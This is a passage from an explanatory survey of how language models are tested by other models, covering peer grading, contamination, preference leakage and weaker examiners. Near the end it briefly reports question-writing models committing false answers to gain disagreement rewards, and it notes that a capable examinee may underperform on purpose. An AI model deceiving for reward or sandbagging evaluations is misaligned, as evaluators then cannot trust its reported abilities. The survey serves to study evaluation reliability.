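In peer examination, every model takes a turn as examiner and the results are combined. Bai and colleagues proposed it to widen the range of questions and balance the preferences of individual graders. Their results also show that average scores can mislead. Claude averaged 98%, compared with 77% to 80% for the other three models, largely because it was the only one that didn't take its own difficult test. When the researchers rescaled each examiner's scores so that the highest was 100, the averages ranged only from 97.8 to 99.7.

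Peer models grade a model more accurately than it grades itself. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Margalit and colleagues compared the models' grades with their accuracy on the human answer key. The correlation was 0.904 for grades from peers and 0.538 for grades the models gave themselves. Peers can therefore rank whole models well, but they were less reliable on individual answers. On 540 answers to questions the models had written, peer grades had a correlation of only 0.52 with one human annotator's grades.

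*AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to AutoBencher, compared grading by many models with grading by one. When 12 openly available models graded one another, the rank correlation between their scores and their MMLU-Pro results was 0.78, compared with 0.61 when a single model did all the grading. On GPQA the correlations were 0.63 and 0.59, a negligible difference with so few models. The method gives models with high scores more influence as graders, which Loi and colleagues warn could create an "echo chamber" in which models reinforce one another's weaknesses.

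### Why shared errors survive

Pooling several examiners reduces only the errors on which they differ. Suppose examiner i's error is c + e_i, where c is common to all examiners and e_i is specific to that one. The average error of T examiners is c + (Σ e_i)/T. As T grows, the individual errors tend to cancel, but c remains. Pooling therefore can't add questions about facts that none of the examiners knows, or correct a mistake that they all make in the answer key.

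Models can share many of their errors, as a test on Colombian law shows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 four-option questions to 15 models, with a key checked by legal experts. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, so an examiner that used the vote as its key would have had a wrong answer for about one question in six. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

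On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group as a whole "knows" the answer. That is weak evidence, because 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. Some failures also had causes other than mistaken beliefs, such as questions about a document the models hadn't seen. Even so, nobody could have built a reliable key from the models' answers alone.

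Using the strongest available examiners doesn't solve the problem. Their answer keys contain fewer mistakes, but if Kim, Garg and colleagues' finding about accurate models carries over, the examiners are more likely to share the mistakes that remain. Adding a model from another company helps somewhat, but companies train their models on much of the same text.

### Taking facts from outside the examiner

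Outside documents help with both coverage and the answer key. *SOMA* (2026), which tests how well models understand human movement in video, also restricted the wording of its questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash only filled in fixed question templates, and set rules generated both the correct and the incorrect options from existing annotations of the videos. Templates make dull questions, but they leave little room for bias in the examiner's favour.

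An examiner that receives a whole article can still pick the facts it finds familiar. Choosing paragraphs at random limits this, and choosing facts at random within them limits it further. Documents have their own errors and omissions, but these don't depend on what the examiner knows.

Operators can also use documents to measure the coverage error directly, by having the examiner answer the same questions from memory. Suppose they draw 200 facts at random from a complete list of the 1,000 in the first example. The examiner would know about 120 of them. The examinee would get about 54 of those 120 right, or 45%, and about 6 of the other 80, or 7.5%. Its overall score would be 60 out of 200, or 30%, which is correct. Using only facts the examiner knew would have given 45%, which is 15 points too high.

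## When the examinee has seen the material before

A test built on facts from documents doesn't depend on what the examiner knows, but the examinee has often read the same documents in training. This isn't a flaw in the test, because a model that read about the band Love and Money and can still name its bassist knows who the bassist was. It is a problem, though, if the model has read the test question and its answer.

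Suppose a published test asks which bassist founded Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, and a model was trained on that question and its answer, Bobby Paterson. The model may give the name in response to that wording but fail when asked who played bass in the band's first line-up. If so, its correct answer on the test shows only that it memorized the answer to that question.

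A model may know a fact and still fail to give it when the question takes an unfamiliar form. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), two models learned the same new facts from the same sentences, such as "The capital of X is Y". The first model had earlier seen other capitals only in sentences of that form, while the second had also seen them in four other forms, such as "Capital of A: B". Both could complete the familiar sentence for nearly every new fact. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the second model gave the capital for 97.7% of the facts. The first almost never did, because it had learned the facts but not how to retrieve them in that form.

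Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. An examiner should therefore try several unfamiliar forms, including multiple choice, before concluding that a model has memorised only the question.

Leaked questions also bias a test when the model has truly learned the facts. A test estimates knowledge of a whole subject from a sample of facts, and the sample is no longer representative if training covered those facts better than the rest. Suppose a model knows 40% of a subject, and 30% of the test questions have leaked. If it has picked up the answers to 80% of the leaked questions it would otherwise have missed, it scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 54.4%. That is about 14 points too high, whether the model memorized strings of words or learned the facts.

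### Published questions and shared documents

Questions usually leak because the test's creators post them online with the answers, other websites copy them, and a developer collects those pages as training data for its next model. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that searches such collections for test questions. In a large majority of the contaminated entries it found, both the question and its answer appeared word for word. These leaks raise the scores of models trained after publication but not those of older models, so they exaggerate how much newer models have learned.

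OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that models can remember parts of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public code repositories. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task with its solution and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the solution, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled solutions to particular tasks. OpenAI published examples but no rates, so the extent of the problem is unclear.

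Some of what these models remembered came from sources other than the test. In one task, the hidden checks required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django, a widely used web framework, had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. A factual test should count this knowledge of Django, but it is an unfair advantage in a test of programming skill.

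If the examiner writes questions from Wikipedia articles and the examinee trained on those articles, the test still measures how many of Wikipedia's facts the examinee knows. But it overestimates the examinee's knowledge of the subject as a whole, because facts missing from Wikipedia tend to be rarer in training data too.

### Training on the examiner's output

Developers often use distillation, which trains a small model (the student) on text written by a larger one. If the larger model then serves as the examiner, two effects raise the estimate of what the student knows. The examiner is likely to ask about the facts it tends to write about, which the student has practised. If the examiner also supplies the answer key from memory, the student gets credit for mistakes it learned from the examiner. Any true facts the student learned from the examiner are still real knowledge.

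The best evidence about such pairs concerns a third effect, which is on grading. Preference leakage is the undeserved credit that a judge gives to a student model trained on the judge's own output or on a related model's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained students on each set of answers, using copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B. The three teachers compared the students' replies to open-ended questions from two existing chat tests.

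For two students i and j, the preference leakage score is

PLS = ½ × [(W_i − A_i) / A_i + (W_j − A_j) / A_j]

W_i is the share of comparisons that student i wins when its own teacher judges, and A_i is the average of its win rates under the two teachers. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%. The table shows the results for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

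| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's output (same prompts) | 19.3% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's output (new prompts) | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

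The effect depends heavily on which teachers are compared. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was only −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students, perhaps because these two teachers rate similar writing highly. Three teachers are too few to show how common large scores are. The smallest students tended to have the highest scores, which matters because examinees are often small models.

Style seems to explain much of the bias. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the replies to remove their style, the score for one pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not recognise their own students' replies, but a small trained classifier could identify which of the three kinds of student had written a reply 82.4% of the time. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

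This doesn't show that teachers' questions are easier for their students, because the questions came from existing tests. It also matters little for names and dates that a grader can compare with a written key. An examiner should leave the grading of long explanations to a model from another family.

### Do related models fail on the same questions?

Song and colleagues' search produced a separate set of questions for each examinee, concentrated on that model's weak spots, and they then gave each set to the other models. GPT-4o-mini's results had a correlation of 0.917 with GPT-4o's on the set made for GPT-4o, but only 0.423 on the set made for GPT-4o-mini. Song and colleagues conjecture that GPT-4o-mini may be a distilled model trained to imitate GPT-4o.

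But the same asymmetry could arise if GPT-4o-mini simply knew less. Suppose it knows nothing that GPT-4o doesn't, and each set has 100 questions.

| Question set | Both right | Only GPT-4o right | Both wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's weak spots | 60 | 4 | 36 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini's weak spots | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.42 |

Both models fail on GPT-4o's weak spots, so their results agree there. GPT-4o-mini's weak spots include many facts that only GPT-4o gets right, so their results agree less there. These invented numbers closely match the published correlations without assuming any distillation. The lower correlation is also no higher than the 0.4 to 0.5 that Song and colleagues found between models from different companies, such as Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o. Shared unusual wrong answers would be better evidence that one model had learned from the other.

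### Questions reused in training

In the fourth route, an examiner finds questions that a model gets wrong, a developer trains the model on those questions and their answers, and the examiner tests it again. This practice is useful, but a second test that reuses the old questions overstates the improvement.

In the earlier example, a model answered 40% of questions on weak topics correctly and 90% of the rest. Weak topics held a tenth of all facts, so the model knew 85% overall. If the developer trains it on the 800 questions about weak topics and it then gets 95% of them right, the reweighted estimate rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 90.5%. But if those questions cover only 1% of the facts in the weak topics, and the model learned nothing else, it still knows only about 85% of all facts.

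Holding back half of the questions is not always enough. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, raised its accuracy on the other half from 66% to 87%. Its accuracy on a similar test from another source stayed at about 28%, but that is near chance, so it is weak evidence that the training taught no general skill. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, accuracy rose 17 points on the trained half and 2 on the other.

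This spillover should be smaller between unrelated facts, since learning who founded one band does not reveal who founded another. A model could still learn patterns in the examiner's questions, such as the kinds of wrong answers it offers. The second test should therefore use new facts and, if possible, a different question writer.

### When the human test is the contaminated one

Contamination can also make a sound new test look biased. Yuan and colleagues used human-written tests as their baseline for self-bias. Some models scored lower on nearly all the model-written tests than on the human-written ones, and the researchers suspected that these models had seen the human-written tests before.

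Suppose every model in a group would score 60% on an unseen test, but half of them have seen the human test and score 72% on it. The group's average on the human test is then 66%. A new test that none of them has seen will appear biased even if it is fair to every model. A model that has seen the human test has a relative performance (its score divided by the group's average) of 72/66 = 1.09 on that test and 60/60 = 1.00 on the new one, so the new test appears biased against it by 0.09. A model that has not seen the human test has a relative performance of 60/66 = 0.91 on that test and 1.00 on the new one, so the new test appears biased in its favour by 0.09.

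Yuan and colleagues checked their suspicion with ConStat, which predicts each model's score on the human-written test from its scores on model-written ones and looks for actual scores that are too far above the prediction. It flagged DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B in both mathematics and language understanding, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in language understanding only. These were the models that the new tests had appeared to put at a disadvantage.

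This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both analyses compare the same two kinds of test. A model that is unusually good at the skills the human test emphasises would also look contaminated. Both models flagged in mathematics were trained to reason at length, which might help them more on the human problems. The finding also affects individual models more than the overall result. In Yuan and colleagues' first experiment, the seven models were their own reference group, so their relative performances on any test average exactly 1. Contamination can therefore shift self-bias between models but cannot change its average of 0.103.

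### Looking for traces of a question

The most direct check is to search for the question in the training data, or on the web if the developer keeps the data secret. Balepur and colleagues use a web search and a language model to flag questions that appear online almost word for word. They ignore pages that contain only the knowledge needed to answer, which is the right rule for a test of knowledge. The check misses reworded copies and anything that was never on the public web.

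Reworded copies of test problems are common. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for problems with the same solution as a test problem. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 76% of those in a set from CodeForces, a programming contest site. None of the filters that developers normally use removed more than 6.5% of the copies. For factual questions, a filter that matched more loosely would flag every sentence that states the fact, and so treat ordinary learning as contamination.

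A tester can also show the model the beginning of a question and ask it to fill in the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models part of a mathematics problem, such as the first 60%. A model that correctly fills in the rest and answers the problem has probably seen it before. This test works poorly for short factual questions, whose endings are easy to guess, and it misses models that saw the question worded differently.

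Statistical methods check the model's probabilities for signs of memorisation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that most of these methods did little better than chance when a reasoning model had seen test questions and worked solutions in the final stage of training. Failing to find a trace is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a question, though finding one is good evidence that it has.

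### Rewording and changed details

If a model has memorised only a question's wording, rewording the question should lower its accuracy. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies this test to MMLU questions by having GPT-4o either paraphrase a question or replace a name with an indirect description. A drop in accuracy after the second change is harder to interpret, because the model being tested also has to know whom the description fits.

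Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of updating questions. They chose ten models that showed no sign of having seen any of five test sets, then trained them on the original questions. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a model without this training gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the update. Resistance is the share of updated questions on which a model gets the same result before and after this training. The table gives averages for the milder form of training on MMLU and RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places.

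| Update | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Several changes at once | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| New question on related facts | 0.66 | 0.97 | – | – |

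No form of rewording significantly improved resistance on all five test sets. Heavy rewording can also make the answer key wrong. One combination of changes turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which has a different answer.

Part of this apparent failure is knowledge that a test should count. If a model trains on a question about an invented person and then answers it in new words, it has learned the fact, though Sun and colleagues count this as low resistance. Translation into Chinese probably worked on RepliQA because facts learned in one language often don't carry over to another, so translation would also hide real knowledge. The high fidelity on RepliQA means little, since untrained models presumably missed nearly all the invented facts in any wording. Rewording can show whether a model remembers more than a string of words, but leaked facts are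 still not a fair sample of what it knows.

A sharper test is to change a detail so that the correct answer changes. One earlier question was which museum hosted the exhibition "Six Feet Under" from September 2007 to March 2008, and the answer was the Deutsches Hygiene-Museum in Dresden. Changing the dates to November 2006 through January 2007 makes the correct answer the Kunstmuseum Bern. A model that still gives the Dresden museum may be repeating a memorised answer.

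*LastingBench* (2025) rewrote questions that come with a document so that they contradicted the originals. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of them. The documents had not changed, so some models may have found the old answer there and ignored the change to the question. Similarly, a model might answer "Dresden" to the museum question because it knows of only one venue. A repeated answer is therefore a reason to investigate contamination but doesn't prove it.

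### New documents and private questions

A model cannot have memorised a question based on a document published after its training data ended. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand long online discussions, compared threads from Stack Exchange's 2008 to 2018 archives with threads posted on Hacker News in early 2026. The models did not do systematically better on the older threads. But the two sets of threads also came from different sites, and the test measures reading rather than recall, so the paper does not rule out contamination.

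Questions written from new documents can't test recall if the facts are also new. The model can only guess or infer the answers, so its score doesn't measure what it learned earlier. Such questions are still useful for estimating how often a model guesses correctly. To measure old knowledge, the examiner needs new questions about old facts, which could be written from a recent article about medieval coins, for example. The wording would be new, although an older test may have asked about the same coins.

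A better comparison uses old facts that no published test has covered. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar approach in mathematics, GSM1k, for which people wrote new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. For facts, an examiner could draw 200 unused ones at random from the articles behind a published test. If a model gets 80% of 200 published questions right and 62% of the new ones, the gap is 18 points, with a standard error of about 4.4. That is far too large to be chance, provided the examiner chose and worded both sets in the same way.

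Keeping questions private prevents most leaks. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mention tests that run only on a private server. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published files and adding marker strings so that developers can filter those files out, though the markers work only if developers look for them. Private questions can still leak during the test, because a company that runs the examinee on its own servers receives every question.

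Keeping questions secret also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones, and a test that resists contamination can still be flawed. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An examiner can reduce the risks of contamination and undetected faults by drawing new questions for each test from a large private pool, then retiring the used ones and publishing them for others to check.

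## Writing questions for a model that knows more than the examiner

The most capable models have no stronger model to examine them, so the examiner may know less than the examinee. This weak-to-strong setting reverses the earlier example of a subject with 1,000 facts. The examiner now knows 300 of them, and the examinee knows 600, including 270 of the examiner's 300. If the examiner asks from memory about everything it knows, the examinee gets 90% of the questions right, although it knows only 60% of the subject.

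The examinee lacks 400 facts, but the examiner knows only 30 of these, so it cannot find the other 370 gaps however many questions it writes. The score also understates differences in knowledge between examinees. A better examinee that knows 800 facts, 285 of them shared with the examiner, would score 95%. A 20-point difference in knowledge therefore produces only a 5-point difference in score, which chance could easily hide in a test of 100 questions.

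Mistakes in the answer key also do more harm near the ceiling. Suppose the examiner asks about 50 more facts that it has wrong, and the examinee knows 35 of them. The examiner will report 35 gaps that don't exist, more than the 30 real gaps it found among the facts it knows.

### How well weaker examiners do

In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten models questioned one another over 3,600 rounds without search or other tools. The questioner saw how its opponent had done on earlier questions and had to supply an answer to each new question and a way to check it. A question reached the opponent only if three other models all judged it sound. The table shows five of the ten models.

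| Model | Accuracy when answering | Its questions that exposed a failure | Its questions that the judges rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.6% | 23.1% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.6% | 5.3% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 4.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 66.6% | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 64.7% | 3.1% | 20.8% |

The weakest answerer, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, exposed a failure with about 11 of its 360 questions, compared with 83 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had slightly easier opponents because no model faced itself, but this explains little of the gap. Still, models that answered well did not always write good questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most questions rejected, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash exposed slightly fewer failures than GPT-5.2. Some rejected questions came with calculations that contradicted the proposed answer. Others asked for a program's output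 without naming the language or library version it depended on.

The ceiling was clearest on factual subjects. When Chen and colleagues limited a tournament to the humanities and social science, the models answered 98.3% of the questions correctly, and only 1.4% of the proposed questions exposed a failure, compared with 12.4% in quantitative reasoning. These figures include questions from strong models as well as weak ones, so even strong models find few factual gaps in one another when they write questions from memory.

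The few failures that questioners find show where a model is more likely to fail again. Once a model had failed in a domain, it missed 18.3% of the questions that other models wrote in that domain, compared with 3.6% in domains where it had not failed. No human experts audited the questions or grades, but a faulty answer key from one questioner would not explain why a model also failed on questions from others.

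Mathematics shows a similar pattern. In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write 30 problems each. Of the valid problems, 39% were solved by every other model. At least one of the previous top three solvers failed on 27.6% of the problems written by the two strongest newcomers, compared with 8.0% of those written by the other 17 models. But the weakest solver, Gemini 3 Flash on a low reasoning setting, ranked eighth as a writer of difficult problems, while Grok 4.20 ranked seventh as a solver and last as a writer.

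A small model can also ask questions that draw useful information from a larger one. *Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks in Patent Understanding* (2025) tested this with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and found that smaller models' questions suited larger answerers, but larger models' questions did not suit smaller ones. The questions were meant to collect background for understanding patents, so the experiment did not test what the larger model did not know.

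### Adding answers to a stronger model's list

In *Perception of Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models through Semi-open-ended Question Answering*, Wen, Tian and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 953 questions that each call for a list, such as world capitals with more than two official languages. They asked GPT-4 each question three times, which produced 52 answers on average. They then gave the weaker model, Meta's much smaller LLaMA-2-13B, the narrower job of proposing further answers.

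With an ordinary prompt, LLaMA often repeated GPT-4's answers, so the researchers suppressed them. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score before it produces the next one. The method lowers the scores of tokens that begin an answer already on the list:

y₂ = y₁ − λ E E⁺ Δy

Here y₁ holds the original scores and y₂ the adjusted ones. If the existing answers begin with n different tokens, Δy contains 1/n for each of those tokens and 0 for all others. E is the model's final layer, which turns its internal state into scores, and E⁺ approximately reverses that step. Passing Δy back through E⁺ and forward through E spreads the penalty to related tokens, so "peas" becomes less likely if "pea" is already on the list. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

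Microsoft Copilot then searched the web and judged each proposed answer correct, incorrect or unverifiable, while GPT-4 judged the same answers without searching. An answer counted as beyond GPT-4's boundary if it was correct and GPT-4 had left it out, or if GPT-4's verdict differed from Copilot's. Human annotators reviewed Copilot's verdicts for the 200 questions used in the comparison below.

| How LLaMA-2 proposed answers | Size | Share beyond GPT-4's boundary | Overlap with GPT-4's answers |
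|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for more | 13B | 30.0% | 49.0% |
| First tokens suppressed | 7B | 45.8% | 34.2% |
| First tokens suppressed | 13B | 47.0% | 34.4% |
| First tokens and related ones suppressed | 13B | 48.1% | 32.6% |

Most of the improvement came from blocking repeats. Extending the penalty to related tokens and using the larger LLaMA each added about one percentage point. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for more answers, the overlap was 53.5%, so LLaMA was useful mainly because it gave different answers.

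The finding that nearly half of LLaMA's proposals lay beyond GPT-4's boundary overstates what GPT-4 didn't know. Wen and colleagues found that 37.5% of these answers were correct ones that GPT-4 had left off its list but accepted when asked, so they are hardly evidence of a gap. GPT-4's verdict differed from the search-based one for 62.4%, which suggests that only about 30% of all LLaMA's proposals exposed an error or a doubt.

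Some of these were real gaps. LLaMA proposed Malabo in Equatorial Guinea, a country whose official languages include Spanish, French and Portuguese. GPT-4 had left it out and, when asked, named only Spanish and Pidgin English. Other cases are doubtful. LLaMA listed plantains as a food rich in vitamin A, and the search supported it. GPT-4's reply that plantains contain vitamin A, but not in very high amounts, is defensible because "rich" has no fixed threshold.

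Wen and colleagues did not test a version without web search, so they did not measure how much it contributed. But the search was the first check on whether each proposal was true. Without it, the experiment would have produced a list of candidates and no independent way to tell which were true. GPT-4, the stronger model, wrote the questions, and LLaMA suggested where to look.

### Questions that the examiner cannot answer

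Less capable examiners in Ask-E mostly failed by writing questions that were too easy. An examiner can avoid this by asking something it can't answer itself. Pratt and colleagues point out that people can know a problem is too hard for a solver without being able to solve it themselves. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when they wrote.

Asking a model to list every mayor of a village since 1850 can expose a failure, but it does not show where the model's knowledge ends. A model that cannot answer may or may not know which country the village is in. To find the boundary, the examiner needs closely related questions, some of which the examinee gets right and some wrong, with reliable answers to all of them. Questions that the examinee almost always misses also provide little information about its overall ability. A capable examinee may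 also underperform deliberately, which makes a wrong answer weaker evidence of ignorance.

The examiner therefore has to get its answers from somewhere other than its own memory.

### Documents and databases

Giving the examiner a document lets it ask about facts it has never learned. For example, Xu, Jin and colleagues recount a mathematical contest of 1535 between Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior. An examiner that had never heard of either man could read the passage and ask, "How many problems did Tartaglia and Fior each set the other in their contest of 1535?" The answer, 30, is in the text.

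Drawing facts at random from documents that cover the whole subject removes the ceiling in the opening example, because the examinee will then score about 60% whatever the examiner knows. The examiner still has to read accurately and write a clear question, and a small model will probably do this less reliably than GPT-4o did.

An examiner can combine fields in a database to answer questions that no single document answers. For example, "Which world capitals are in countries with more than two official languages?" takes one simple filter on a table of countries. The filter returns the whole list, so the examiner can count omissions as well as wrong entries, whereas Wen and colleagues could only check answers that a model had proposed. Adding a condition, such as a population below one million, makes the question harder to answer with little extra work for the examiner.

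The database must record the right fields in the right form. South Africa has three capitals, so grading against a table with one capital per country would mark two correct answers as wrong.

### Answers from running a program

An examiner can set a question it couldn't work out itself and still be sure of the answer, as long as it can write a program to compute it. For example, "What is the sum of the digits of 2 to the power of 100?" takes one line of code, and the answer is 115.

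Programs also make it easy to look for the point where the examinee starts to fail. The examiner can ask for the same sum with exponents of 10, 30, 100 and 300. If the examinee, working without tools, succeeds at 30 and fails at 100, the examiner can try 60 next. It can test several exponents near each level to allow for chance. It should avoid the exponent 1,000, because that is a popular programming exercise whose answer, 1,366, appears on many websites. In *The Token Games* (2026), where models set each other puzzles that a program checks, solvers sometimes won by recognising something they had memorised.

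*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) tested weaker examiners with this kind of answer key. Over 50 rounds, six models took turns writing short programs and asking what the programs would print. Each program was run in a sandbox, an isolated environment for code, to get the correct answer, and the model that wrote the question supplied nine wrong options. Weaker models scored stronger ones consistently and could tell them apart.

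This is the best evidence that a weaker examiner can rank stronger models, but it does not show that the examiner can identify what those models don't know. Some models wrote questions that favoured themselves even though a program supplied the answers. In a smaller version with four models, telling the question writers how each model had done on earlier questions barely changed the rankings, which suggests that the writers made little use of it to target weaknesses.

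Programs mostly test skills such as calculation and tracing code. They can't establish who founded a band unless someone has already put that fact into their data.

### Problems built backwards from a solution

An examiner can sometimes start with the answer and build a question from it. It might multiply the primes 101 and 103 and ask, "Which two prime numbers multiply to give 10,403?" With larger primes, multiplying stays easy but finding the factors soon becomes impractical, so the examiner can pose problems far too hard for it to solve.

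Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, use factorisation as a cautionary example. An examiner that asks for the prime factors of a 600-digit number knows them only because it chose the primes and multiplied them, so the solver's failure may reflect this private information instead of any difference in reasoning. The failure is almost no evidence of how much mathematics the solver knows.

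The same approach can make factual questions harder. If the answer is Robert Delaunay, the examiner can start from the fact that he painted Tristan Tzara in 1923 and replace Tzara's name with a description: "Who painted the 1923 portrait of the Romanian-born poet who helped to found Dada?" The examiner needs only two facts and can check each separately. Pratt and colleagues mention an earlier method, CHASE, that similarly builds hard problems from simpler verifiable parts.

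However, combining facts does not extend coverage beyond what the examiner knows. An examiner that knows 300 facts can form 44,850 pairs, but they all draw on the same 300 facts. The examinee may also know both facts in a pair but fail to connect them, so after a wrong answer the examiner should ask about each fact separately.

### Disagreements between strong models

An examiner can also ask the examinee and another strong model a question that it can't answer itself. If the question has one correct answer and the two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. For example, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues' experiment included the question "Does France share a land border with Brazil?" If one model says yes and the other says no, the examiner has found a failure without knowing the answer. A map shows that the model that said no is wrong, because French Guiana is part of France and borders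 Brazil.

This method can cover any subject on which the examiner can write a sensible question, and it reduces the number of answers that need to be looked up. Suppose the examiner and examinee are both strong models, and each answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 500, each is right alone on 100, and both are wrong on 300. If they give the same wrong answer to 180 of those 300, they disagree on 320 questions in all. Looking up only those 320 answers would reveal 220 of the examinee's 400 gaps and miss the 180 where both models gave the same wrong answer.

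Xu, Jin and colleagues use a similar trigger in mathematics. Their verifier checks a problem only when at least one solver's answer differs from the author's, and then decides whether the problem is sound and which answer is right. It excluded 11 of the 570 problems.

Rewarding an examiner for disagreement alone can encourage deception. Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues had 11 models write yes-or-no questions and commit to an answer, while other models estimated the probability of each answer. The more these estimates differed, the larger the question writer's reward. On questions about what a program would return, 13% of the committed answers were false, and these received 2.4 times as much reward as the true ones. An examiner should therefore receive a reward for disagreement only after a document, program or other independent check has established the correct answer.

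## Grading answers the examiner could not have given

A weaker examiner without an answer key has to judge replies from its own knowledge. Suppose it asks a strong model who painted the 1923 portrait of Tristan Tzara, and the model correctly replies "Robert Delaunay". If the examiner makes GPT-4o's mistake of attributing the portrait to Marcel Janco, it will mark the reply wrong.

Grading the reply again only reduces errors that the grader makes less than half the time. If the grader rejects a correct reply 90% of the time, the majority of five attempts will reject it 99% of the time. If it rejects a correct reply 40% of the time, the majority of five will still reject it 32% of the time.

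Votes from other models provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten models judging which of two replies was better provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Correlation between the judges' errors can explain this. If it averages 0.2, then by the formula for questions from the same paragraph, ten votes equal 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth, and concludes that no way of weighting the votes can recover the lost independence.

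### How many human marks a grader can save

Uncorrected verdicts can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the other 20 wrong. Model A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Graded against the grader's own answers, A scores 90 and B scores 85, because every correct answer beyond the shared 80 counts as a mistake.

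*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) found a milder version of this with real models. When the answers of Llama-3-70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, were used as the key for ten leading models, the ranking changed considerably. A simulated grader that was right only 60% of the time, but made its errors at random, left the ranking almost intact. Systematic errors therefore distort a ranking more than random ones, even when the random ones are more frequent.

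The examiner can have people mark some of the answers and use their marks to correct for the grader's errors, as in the earlier estimates. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many human marks the grader can then save. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The true marks and the grader's verdicts are both simply right or wrong.
- People mark a random sample of the answers.
- The correction uses only the marks and verdicts, not the content of the questions, and its estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.
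- The grader's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the examinee's answers are.

Under these conditions, the grader's verdicts, however many there are, can at most halve the number of human marks needed to reach a given precision.

The limit comes from the correlation ρ between the grader's verdicts and the true marks. If the grader has judged a very large number of answers, the examiner knows almost exactly what share it accepts. The best estimate of the examinee's accuracy is then

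estimate = s̄ + λ(G − ḡ)

Here s̄ is the share of the human-marked sample that is correct, ḡ is the share of that sample the grader accepts, and G is the share of all answers it accepts. If the grader rejects a larger share of the sample than of all answers, the second term raises the estimate to compensate. With the best choice of λ, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times what it would be with human marks alone, so n human marks combined with the grader give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) human marks without it.

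The grader from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, now grades a model that is right 90% of the time.

| Answers | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 810 | 90 | 900 |
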